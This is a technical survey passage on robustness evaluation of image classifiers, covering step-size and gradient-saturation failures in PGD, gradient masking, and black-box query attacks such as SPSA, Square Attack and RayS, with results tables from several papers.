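SORA's adaptive step size matters more on PathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of bowel tissue, again with training and attack budgets of 8/255. FGSM-trained networks had 36.54% accuracy on clean images, 80.81% under FGSM and 0.42% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM had only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for SORA. Removing the adaptive step size lowered SORA's accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, whereas removing the random variation in step size lowered it only to 45.35%.

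*SORA* also reports results for training budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 without stating the attack budget. Accuracy under PGD falls from 66.86% to 27.12% over that range, so the attack budget almost certainly rose too. At 16/255, N-FGSM reached a slightly higher 29.23%, and a method that combines gradients from several random starts fell to zero.

The paper's claim that SORA matches or surpasses other fast methods everywhere is too strong. At 8/255, N-FGSM beat SORA by 2.3 points with a wide network on Tiny ImageNet, and another one-step method beat it by 5.1 points with one of the PathMNIST networks. Two-step PGD needs about 50% more computation than SORA, but it reached 40.84% accuracy against AutoAttack on PathMNIST, compared with 35.54% for SORA with the same network.

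## When does a flat or rising curve come from a failing multi-step attack?

PGD exposed most of the networks that had only learned to resist one-step attacks, but it is also a search and can fail. A rising PGD curve proves that the search failed. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because true accuracy can also stay level for a while.

### Steps that stop short of the edge

PGD that starts from the clean input can move at most $k\alpha$ in $k$ steps of size $\alpha$, so raising the perturbation budget beyond $k\alpha$ doesn't change the search.

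The linear classifier with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, trained at a budget of 0.2, shows how misleading this can be. The harmful direction for each feature is the same everywhere, so PGD never takes a wrong step. Its only weakness is its reach:

$$\hat A(\epsilon)=A\big(\min(\epsilon,\,k\alpha)\big).$$

Suppose the tester uses ten steps of 0.03 at every budget.

| Attack budget | Furthest PGD can move a feature | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
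|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 80.9% | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 80.9% | 0.6% |

The measured curve goes flat at 80.9% while the true curve falls almost to zero. A random start makes this slightly worse, because the starting offsets average out to zero and features that start near the harmful edge reach it before using all ten steps. At a budget of 0.5, the average feature ends up only 0.255 in the harmful direction, compared with 0.3 from a clean start.

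The usual remedy is to increase the step size with the budget. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* takes ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, so their combined length is always 2.5 times the budget.

An attack that can reach the edge may still need many more steps to find the errors. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress and decompress each picture to try to remove the attacker's changes before passing it to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with one compression model, CRDR, set to fill in realistic detail. Without an attack, accuracy was 62.02%.

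| PGD steps | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.08% | 36.10% | 24.36% | 13.86% |
| 50 | 38.08% | 23.30% | 10.86% | 4.06% |
| 100 | 37.12% | 20.84% | 8.86% | 2.54% |
| 400 | 36.92% | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.30% |

This model's measured accuracy is higher under a ten-step attack than under a 400-step attack, by about a quarter at 2/255 and by a factor of more than ten at 16/255. The main comparison in *Keep It Real* used ten steps, so the 34.50% it reports for this model at 4/255 is much too high.

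### Steps that are too coarse

Making the step grow with the budget can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that, along some direction, a classifier gets a picture wrong only when the shift is between 3/255 and 7/255, and the loss peaks at 5/255. If the step is a quarter of the budget, PGD with a budget of 8/255 moves from 0 to 2/255 and then to 4/255, where it finds the error. With a budget of 32/255, the first step goes to 8/255, past the error. The slope there points back, so the next step returns to 0, and PGD alternates between these two points until it runs out of steps. A set of such pictures would give a rising curve.

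Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD), which AutoAttack uses, to set its own step size. It starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. In the example above, four halvings would cut the step from 64/255 to 4/255, which is short enough to land on the error.

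With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD reduced accuracy further than the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 models. Average accuracy under APGD was 54.00%, compared with 54.84% under the best-performing PGD version, a much smaller gain than the one from changing the loss. APGD did worse mainly on models where a fixed step of twice the budget worked best. Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. If the local slope is useless, jumping from one side of the allowed region to the other can work better than climbing in smaller steps.

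### A loss with no gradient left

A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the one-hot label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient with respect to the picture is therefore

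$$\nabla_x \ell=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the classifier is almost certain of the correct answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every coefficient is close to 0 and the loss has saturated. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't stop an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. But if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and the step doesn't change the image.

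With two classes, we can work out when this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the correct class's logit minus the other one. The two coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero at different points:

1. When $\Delta$ exceeds about 17, $e^{-\Delta}$ is too small to change the number 1. The computer therefore rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, and the correct class's coefficient becomes 0.
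2. The wrong class's coefficient lasts longer, because the format can store very small numbers. It keeps full precision down to about $1.2\times10^{-38}$ and reduced precision down to $1.4\times10^{-45}$. The coefficient becomes 0 when $\Delta$ is about 87 or 104, depending on whether the hardware keeps the less precise numbers.

Between the two thresholds, PGD's gradient still has a term for raising the wrong class's score but none for lowering the correct class's. The gradient may also vanish earlier, since backpropagation multiplies these tiny coefficients by other numbers on the way back to the image.

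Saturation depends on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect robustness. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but turns a gap of 10 into a gap of 100. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method that controls neural level sets. Almost every entry of its input gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant.

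*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a network of this kind with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. A 100-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 79.12% with cross-entropy loss, but to 40.07% with the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. AutoAttack reduced it to 39.77%. GAMA, a gradient attack, reduced it only to 79.69%, even though it gave the lower accuracies in the training-budget comparisons. An attack that is strong against one kind of network can therefore fail almost completely against another.

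### The logit-ratio loss

Croce and Hein's replacement for cross-entropy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator measures how far the correct class's logit is above the highest logit among the other classes, and the loss is positive only when the classifier makes an error. The loss has no exponentials, so confidence alone can't shrink the gradient to zero. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits.

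For example, take logits of 50, 10 and −10, with the first class correct. The cross-entropy coefficient for the correct class rounds to zero, and the largest of the other coefficients is about $4\times10^{-18}$. The DLR loss is $-40/60$, or about −0.67, and it stays the same if we divide all the logits by 10, since $-4/6$ is the same ratio.

The DLR loss doesn't always give the stronger attack. In Yu, Xu and colleagues' comparison, it left the saturated network with 45.10% accuracy, five points more than the plain margin loss did. It also left all five of their MNIST networks with 0.16 to 0.80 points more accuracy than cross-entropy did.

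The paper's own method keeps cross-entropy but, before each step, divides the logits by the gap between the top two and multiplies them by a factor that makes the main coefficient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. With two classes, the best factor is about 1.28. The exact value hardly matters. On the saturated network, the method left accuracy at 40.12% with the best factor and 40.15% with a factor of 1.

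Yu, Xu and colleagues argue that rounding errors are a fundamental reason why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. Their argument is convincing for the saturated network. On their other CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, rescaling lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points, and rounding may not explain those drops. Rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class, so it would change PGD's direction even with exact arithmetic.

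### Ballot-mark classifiers

Saturation can occur without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) used ordinary training for six classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. Their first greyscale dataset contains 42,679 pictures of clearly blank or filled bubbles. The second adds 423,703 artificial marks close to the border between blank and filled.

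Clear bubbles are easy to tell apart, and some networks became extremely confident. Mahmood and colleagues computed the gradient at the first step of PGD for 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained on the clear bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000. For a small three-layer network, it was zero for all the filled bubbles and none of the blank ones, and for a linear classifier it was never zero.

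One zero gradient came from logits of 49.218 and −48.582. The gap of 97.8 gives the wrong class a probability of about $3.4\times10^{-43}$, which was treated as zero. Hardware may store a number this small with less precision or round it to zero. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which gave the wrong class a probability of about $1.3\times10^{-16}$, and its gradient remained nonzero.

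The DLR loss has to be changed for this task because a two-class model has no third-highest logit. Using the second-highest instead would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified picture, so the gradient would be zero. Mahmood and colleagues drop the denominator, which leaves the plain margin. The size of the gradient then depends on the scale of the logits again, but this hardly matters to an attack that uses only the gradient's sign.

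They ran APGD with both losses on 1,000 clear bubbles that each model had classified correctly. The table shows the accuracies for the three convolutional networks. "Clear" and "borderline" refer to the first and second training sets, and the column headings are budgets in units of 1/255.

| Network and training set | Loss | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer, clear | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
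| Three-layer, clear | DLR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| Three-layer, borderline | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| Three-layer, borderline | DLR | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, clear | Cross-entropy | 98.4% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, clear | DLR | 98.4% | 13.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, borderline | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
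| VGG-16, borderline | DLR | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear | DLR | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, borderline | DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last ResNet-20 appears to become almost four times as accurate under the cross-entropy attack when the budget rises from 4/255 to 16/255, but the attack with the DLR loss fools it on every image at every budget. No DLR curve in the table rises. The choice of loss made little difference for the other three models (the linear classifier and two transformers), except at 4/255, where one transformer kept 24.3% accuracy with cross-entropy and 1.1% with DLR.

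The curve for the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles has no such warning sign. Its accuracy under cross-entropy is 100% at every budget, even 255/255, which lets the attacker replace a blank bubble with a filled one.

The 100% entries in the DLR rows don't show that those networks are robust either. The networks weren't trained to resist attacks, and their accuracy under the DLR attack is only an upper bound on their true robust accuracy.

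Zero gradients at the first step can't explain all of APGD's failures. For the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks, Mahmood and colleagues found zero gradients on only 179 of the 1,000 bubbles, but the model's accuracy of 64.7% at 16/255 means that APGD failed on far more. One possible reason is that APGD's first step grows with the budget, so a larger budget may move more bubbles into regions where the loss is saturated.

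### Gradients that lead the wrong way

An attack can fail even when its gradient is nonzero. Mahmood and colleagues also printed their adversarial bubbles, scanned them and cleaned up the scans with a denoising network. On blank bubbles, the linear classifier's accuracy was 84.8% with no attack, 98.4% at a budget of 4/255 and 22.6% at 8/255. The attack had computed its gradients without the printer, scanner or denoiser, so it was optimising against a different system from the one tested. The proof that true accuracy can't rise also assumes that the same digital picture always gets the same answer, and printing noise can break that assumption.

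*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares two six-layer CIFAR-10 networks, one trained by supervised learning and the other by reinforcement learning, under 250-step $\ell_2$ PGD at seven budgets. Accuracy fell from 74.88% to 5.00% for the supervised network but only from 74.98% to 55.77% for the reinforcement-learning network. The paper attributes the difference to the reinforcement-learning network's small, unstable gradients, which resist optimisation. That explains why PGD has trouble finding adversarial examples, but it isn't evidence that fewer exist. The shallow curve therefore can't establish robustness by itself, even though it falls in the expected direction.

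Räber and colleagues checked for this problem in Hyperprior, one of their defences, which is a learned compression model designed to keep the decompressed picture close to the original. A 400-step PGD attack barely affected its accuracy, which was 79.20% without an attack, 78.92% at 4/255, 79.18% at 8/255 and 77.84% at 16/255. When they replaced the gradient through the compression model with random noise, accuracy was 79.22%, 78.74% and 76.58% at the same budgets. Noise worked about as well as the real gradient, and slightly better at the two larger budgets, so the real gradient was giving the attack no useful direction.

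Other ways of computing the gradient broke the defence. The table gives Hyperprior's accuracy under PGD attacks with ten steps.

| How the attack computes gradients | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the compression model | 78.84% | 78.72% |
| On the classifier alone, ignoring the defence | 48.76% | 27.16% |
| As if the compression model left the picture unchanged | 10.94% | 3.18% |
| Through a substitute network trained to imitate the compression model | 0.98% | 0.02% |

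The last two attacks run the real defence to get the classifier's output and use an approximation only when computing the gradient with respect to the image. Ten steps were enough once the gradient was usable, although 400 steps had failed before.

The attack budget may influence gradient masking, although Räber and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because it only changes the size of the region the attack searches. They infer that if a model fails at large budgets, the accuracy it keeps at small ones is more likely to be genuine. A model's gradient at a given picture doesn't depend on the budget, but the budget affects which pictures the attack visits, and the gradient may be useful at some of them and useless at others. The VGG-16 trained with borderline marks had 0% accuracy at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255 under the same attack and loss.

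Their own results support this. For another compression model, ELIC, the real gradient gave the stronger attack at 4/255, leaving 16.43% compared with 17.98% for the substitute network. At 8/255 the substitute was stronger, leaving 4.98% compared with 9.01% for the real gradient. They also suggest that masking increases at 16/255 for CRDR, because the pictures no longer resemble natural ones. A defense's failure at large budgets rules out total masking like Hyperprior's, but partial masking at small budgets remains possible.

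### What the usual checks can show

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) applied several common checks to the same CIFAR-10 networks. In the table, "gradient clipping" means ordinary training with a limit on the size of the gradients used to update the weights. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defences. The unbounded attack is PGD without the projection back to the allowed set.

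| Network | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unbounded | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |

An unbounded attack should succeed on every picture, since it can turn the picture into one from another class. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. This check catches the failure on Adversarial Interpolation, which keeps 4% accuracy, and on the ballot ResNet-20, which kept 100%. It misses the failure on Feature Scatter, whose accuracy falls to zero under an unbounded attack even though PGD overestimates its accuracy at 8/255 by at least 28.5 points. Large perturbations can succeed in almost any direction, so their success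 is weak evidence that PGD searches a small region well. Even without the projection, the attack needs enough steps to reach perturbations that large.

Another check is whether accuracy rises with the budget, though a small rise is weak evidence that the attack is failing. Hyperprior's accuracy rose by 0.26 points between 4/255 and 8/255, which is 13 of the 5,000 pictures tested. The flatness of the curve is much stronger evidence against that attack. A falling curve doesn't show whether an attack is working, as in Gomes's table, where PGD accuracy falls between 8/255 and 16/255 on all four networks.

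Iterative attacks should also beat one-step attacks. If PGD does worse than FGSM, the tester has probably set it up badly, since PGD can recompute its direction after every step. All four networks also pass this test. PGD beats FGSM by 2.5 points on Adversarial Interpolation, but AutoAttack then finds errors on another 34.5% of the pictures. Gomes adds that a large gap between the two attacks is also a warning, because the gradient at the clean picture is then a poor guide. Such a gap appears in both gradient clipping and catastrophic overfitting, but comparing the two attacks can't reveal a network on which both fail equally.

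Many papers also increase the number of steps or restarts. *MemLoss* (2025), which introduces a form of adversarial training that reuses old adversarial examples, found that this lowered accuracy only slightly and concluded that its networks were free of gradient masking. The test shows that PGD has stopped improving, which also happens when the attack is stuck. Hyperprior would have passed easily, since its accuracy at 4/255 was 78.84% after ten steps and 78.92% after 400, though the test sets may have differed slightly.

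*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with and without the paper's method, first raising the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200 at a budget of 8/255, then raising the budget from 2/255 to 64/255 with 20 steps. Accuracy falls in both tests, as expected of a working attack. This makes a crude failure unlikely, but every point comes from PGD, so the tests would miss a weakness that PGD has at every setting. Changing the loss, replacing the gradient with noise or adding a query attack tests for different weaknesses.

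### Carrying successful examples to larger budgets

Carrying successful perturbations forward removes every rise from a measured curve. For increasing budgets $\epsilon_1<\epsilon_2<\dots$, let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if picture $i$ survives a separate attack at $\epsilon_j$ and 0 if the attack fools the model. The carried-forward accuracy is then

$$\hat A_{\text{carried}}(\epsilon_k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\prod_{j\le k}s_{ij}.$$

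Each larger budget multiplies the product by another 0 or 1, so the result can only stay the same or fall. The result is also at least as good an estimate as $\hat A(\epsilon_k)$.

But the carried-forward curve would never rise, even if the attacks at larger budgets did nothing. On the ballot ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks, the separate cross-entropy runs left 16.8% accuracy at 4/255 and about 64% at the largest budgets. If each budget was tested on the same pictures, carrying the successful examples forward would bring every later value down to 16.8% or less. This is closer to the true value of 0%, but it removes the rise that shows the attack is failing, so a reader could think the network is robust on a few pictures. For the VGG-16, carrying forward would correct the 45.3% at 255/255 to 0%. For the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, it would change nothing, since the attack never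 succeeded at any budget.

Carrying results forward can also make a test meaningless. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* applies four tests for gradient masking to one example per trained model and condition, and all 50 cases pass. One test requires that the carried-forward loss never falls as the budget grows, but carrying results forward guarantees this. Only the separate runs could fail this test, and some did.

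## How do black-box query attacks find errors without gradients?

A gradient attack can stall because its gradients are zero or point the wrong way, and running it longer may not help. A black-box query attack submits altered pictures to the model and uses only the model's outputs, so it can attack a system that contains a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. It needs many queries, and if it runs out of them too early, it overestimates robustness just as a failed gradient attack does.

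### Scores, labels and substitute models

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's probabilities and can tell that a small change to the input helped if the probability of the correct class drops from 0.90 to 0.89. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only that the label stayed the same, and so learns nothing from that change. The attacker therefore has to work near the decision boundary, where small changes can switch the label.

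A transfer attack does not query the target during its search, so its success depends on how similar the target is to the substitute model. Uesato and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier protected by a denoising network, at a budget of 2/255. Its accuracy was 75% when they built the attack on the classifier alone and 0% when they ran PGD through both networks. A JPEG defence had 15% accuracy against a transfer attack and 0% against a score-based attack.

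*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks dropped from 87.39% to 2.17% against an adversarially trained network from 2020. Using robust networks as substitutes raised success rates by 6.49 percentage points on average. Searching longer on a poor substitute can't close such a gap, because it only finds better attacks on the substitute. Some newer attacks combine transfer with queries, using the queries to adjust the weight given to each of several substitutes.

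### Estimating a gradient one value at a time

Let $m(x)$ be the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. The attacker wants to push it below zero. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the slope of a similar loss for each colour value by moving that value slightly up and slightly down:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{m(x+he_i)-m(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ changes only value $i$, and $h$ is a small spacing. Each slope takes two queries. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so one gradient needs 6,144 queries, and a 100-step attack would need 614,400. A one-sided version, which reuses the score at $x$, needs 3,073 queries per gradient. The two-sided estimate requires 536,406 queries per gradient for the 299 × 299 pictures that the Inception-v3 network takes.

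Chen and colleagues estimate 128 slopes at a time and update only the corresponding values, which avoids computing a full gradient before every step. For large pictures, they also search for a small noise pattern and enlarge it to full size.

The spacing needs some care. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) give a bound that, for a single one-sided slope, comes to

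$$\text{error}\le\frac{Lh}{2}+\frac{2\epsilon_f}{h},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the slope changes and $\epsilon_f$ is the largest error in a returned score. With $L=10$ and $\epsilon_f=10^{-7}$, the best spacing is 0.0002 and the bound is 0.002. A spacing of 0.01 raises the bound to 0.05 because the loss curves, and a spacing of 0.00001 raises it to 0.02 because the rounding errors no longer look small next to the difference in scores.

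### Random directions: fewer queries, more noise

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack, moves every value at once. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1.
2. Query the model at $x+\delta v$ and $x-\delta v$, and divide the difference in margin by $2\delta$.
3. Multiply the result by $v$ to get an estimate of the whole gradient.
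4. Average the estimates from $n$ directions, take a step that lowers the margin, and project back into the budget.

One direction costs two queries however large the picture is. If $g$ is the true gradient and the margin is nearly linear over the distance $\delta$, the estimate for value $j$ is

$$g_j+\sum_{i\ne j} g_i v_i v_j.$$

The sum is noise from the other values. It averages to zero over many directions, but in any one estimate it is usually far larger than $g_j$. If all 3,072 slopes have the same size, the noise has a standard deviation about 55 times the size of $g_j$. Averaging over $n$ directions divides that standard deviation by $\sqrt n$.

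An $\ell_\infty$ attack mostly needs the signs of the slopes. The table shows the expected share of signs that the coordinate-wise attacker gets right in this equal-slopes example if it guesses the ones it hasn't yet measured.

| Queries | SPSA | One value at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 58.1% | 52.1% |
| 2,000 | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| 4,000 | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| 6,144 | 84.1% | 100% |

SPSA does better than finite differences when the attacker has few queries, and worse when the attacker has enough to estimate nearly the whole gradient. Berahas and colleagues show that random-direction methods need at least about as many directions as there are input dimensions to match finite differences, and they see no advantage in using these methods for standard optimisation. But they require an estimate close to the true gradient, and an attack can succeed with a much less accurate one.

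In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how well an attack works with only some of the gradient's signs correct. They gave a one-step ImageNet attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% were correct. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the classifier got more than 60% of the pictures wrong. In the equal-slopes example, SPSA gets 60% of the signs right with about 400 queries. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) reports a complete attack that used fewer queries than estimating one full gradient would take. Using random directions, it made an undefended CIFAR-10 network choose a particular wrong class in 99.6% of cases, with 4,910 queries on average.

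More directions per step still make the attack more reliable. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA for up to 300 steps on 100 ImageNet pictures, against an undefended network with 75% clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 29% with 256 estimates per step, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048, and 0% with 8,192. The last setting allows almost 2.5 million estimates per picture.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that estimating the gradient from random directions is close to the best possible method if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, and the gradient changes little from one step to the next. An attack that used both facts cut the failure rate on Inception-v3 from 22.2% to 4.6%, within 10,000 queries per picture.

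All of these methods still follow the slope of the loss, so an accurate gradient estimate won't help if the true gradient doesn't lead toward an error. However, SPSA's finite step $\delta$ can smooth over very small fluctuations in the loss.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, drop the slope altogether. Their score-based attack makes a random change, checks whether the margin fell, and keeps or discards the change. The $\ell_\infty$ version with budget $\epsilon$ runs like this:

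1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel up or down by the full $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, with a side length set by a schedule.
3. For each colour channel, add either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to the whole square at random. Clip the result to the budget and to the valid pixel range.
4. Query the model once. Keep the new picture if the margin is smaller than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the old one.
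5. Repeat with squares that shrink over time, until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

The $2\epsilon$ in step 3 is large enough to move a value from one edge of the budget to the other. Suppose a colour value was originally 100 and the budget is 8, so the stripes have set it to either 92 or 108. Adding 16 turns 92 into 108, the upper edge. It also turns 108 into 124, which clipping brings back to 108.

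The first squares usually cover 5% of the picture. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves that share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a 32 × 32 picture, the side length starts at 7 pixels, shrinks to 5, 4, 3 and 2, and reaches 1 pixel after 2,000 queries. Large squares can change the margin a lot early on, and small ones make corrections that a large square would spoil.

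Step 4 only compares two numbers, so the attack works even if the gradient is zero at the current picture, provided that some square changes the margin. If the returned scores are rounded so heavily that no square changes them, the search has no differences to guide it, so Andriushchenko and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that gradient masking does not affect the attack. Random predictions can also mislead the search, because a change may appear to help by chance. Dong and colleagues found that defences with random predictions were quite resistant to query attacks, which they attribute to unreliable search directions.

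Square Attack keeps nearly every value at the edge of the budget because successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbations are usually found there. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, the worst perturbation is also a corner of the allowed set, where every value has moved by the full $\epsilon$. Searching only the corners leaves two choices per value instead of a continuous range. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) gives the same justification for an earlier method, the Parsimonious attack.

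Because Square Attack tries only corners of the allowed set, it can miss errors that occur only inside the set, such as those that a network makes partway along the FGSM direction after collapsing during one-step adversarial training. But it still has many more chances than FGSM to find a corner that causes an error, because it tries thousands of corners and FGSM tries only one.

Searching only corners works poorly under an $\ell_2$ budget, where the allowed set is a ball and strong perturbations are often concentrated on a few pixels. SignHunter, another score-based attack, considered only $\ell_2$ perturbations that change every value by the same magnitude, and it left an MNIST network with 94.9% accuracy at a budget of 2.5. The $\ell_2$ version of Square Attack removes the perturbation from one square window and uses the freed budget in another. It left the same network with 2.4% accuracy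 at the same budget.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the picture. A 4 × 4 block of changed pixels fully covers a 3 × 3 filter in four positions, while a 2 × 8 block never does. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design on an undefended ImageNet network. The attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. It needed 91 when it started from random noise instead of stripes. Every version eventually fooled the network on all the pictures, so on this network the design affected only the number of queries needed.

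Square Attack's stripes seem to work less well on transformers. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), a new attack that learns from earlier queries had a much lower median query count than Square Attack on a vision transformer.

### RayS

Square Attack can't run on labels alone, because most squares leave the label unchanged. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) replaces the margin with the distance to an error along a straight line, which an attacker can measure using only labels. Each line, or ray, starts at the clean picture and follows a direction made of +1s and −1s, so every value moves up or down at the same rate. The rays therefore also point toward the corners of the allowed set.

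1. Start with a direction that raises every value, and no known distance to an error.
2. Reverse the signs in one block of the direction.
3. Query the picture at the best distance so far along the new direction. If the label is still correct, discard the new direction.
4. If the label is wrong, use binary search to find a shorter distance at which the error begins, and keep the new direction.
5. After trying every block, split the direction into twice as many blocks and continue.

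Suppose the best distance so far is 12/255 and the attack budget is 8/255. RayS reverses a block and queries at 12/255. If the model classifies that point correctly, RayS drops the direction after one query. If the model is wrong, RayS tries 6/255 (right), 9/255 (wrong) and 7.5/255 (wrong). The last error is within the budget, and RayS found it four queries after reversing the block.

The check in step 3 saves most of the queries, but it assumes that the model stays wrong beyond the first error on a ray. If the model is wrong only between 3/255 and 7/255 along some ray, a check at 12/255 returns the correct label, and RayS discards a direction that contains an error. The search is also greedy, so it can miss better directions. Chen and Gu prove that with enough queries its basic version ends at a direction that can't be improved by reversing any one sign, but a better direction may differ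 in many signs.

Chen and Gu argue that distance to an error guides an attack better than a loss does. A model can assign the correct class the same probability on two altered pictures, giving them the same cross-entropy, even if a wrong class is nearly as probable on one and not on the other. A shorter distance to an error is always an improvement. Minimizing this distance also makes RayS a minimum-norm attack, so its accuracy curve cannot rise as the budget grows.

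### The number of queries as a second axis

An attack's strength depends on its query limit as well as its perturbation budget, but the query limit affects only measured accuracy, not true accuracy. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against queries with the budget fixed, at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. On these curves, a model appears more resistant if an attack needs more queries to break it, even if its accuracy eventually falls to zero. This resistance matters against an attacker who pays for each query or risks detection, but it does not measure how many errors exist.

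A made-up example shows what a single query limit can hide. Two networks start at 80% accuracy. On network A, the attack quickly finds all the errors it can, and accuracy levels off at 40%. On network B, the attack works five times more slowly, but accuracy would eventually level off at 20%.

| Query limit | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| 5,000 | 41.3% | 50.0% |
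| 10,000 | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| 40,000 | 40.0% | 20.2% |

A tester who stops at 5,000 queries wrongly ranks B almost nine points above A and can't detect the mistake from those results alone. Doubling the limit puts A ahead, because B loses 15 points and A barely changes.

Published query limits vary enough to affect results. Andriushchenko and colleagues allow 10,000 queries per picture in their ImageNet comparisons, Dong and colleagues allow 20,000, and Chen and Gu allow 40,000 when they test robust networks. Addepalli and colleagues say Square Attack and RayS need 5,000 to 10,000 queries and warn that smaller limits weaken both significantly. That range fits how RayS works on CIFAR-10, where going once through every block size, down to single values, means trying 7,167 directions, and each direction requires at least one query. Chen and Gu's accuracy curves became stable after about 10,000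 directions.

A query limit that is high enough for one attack can be too low for another. With 20,000 queries at 8/255, SPSA reduced the accuracy of one of Dong and colleagues' adversarially trained networks to 61.1%, while NATTACK reduced it to 48.6%. SPSA therefore failed to find errors on at least an eighth of the pictures.

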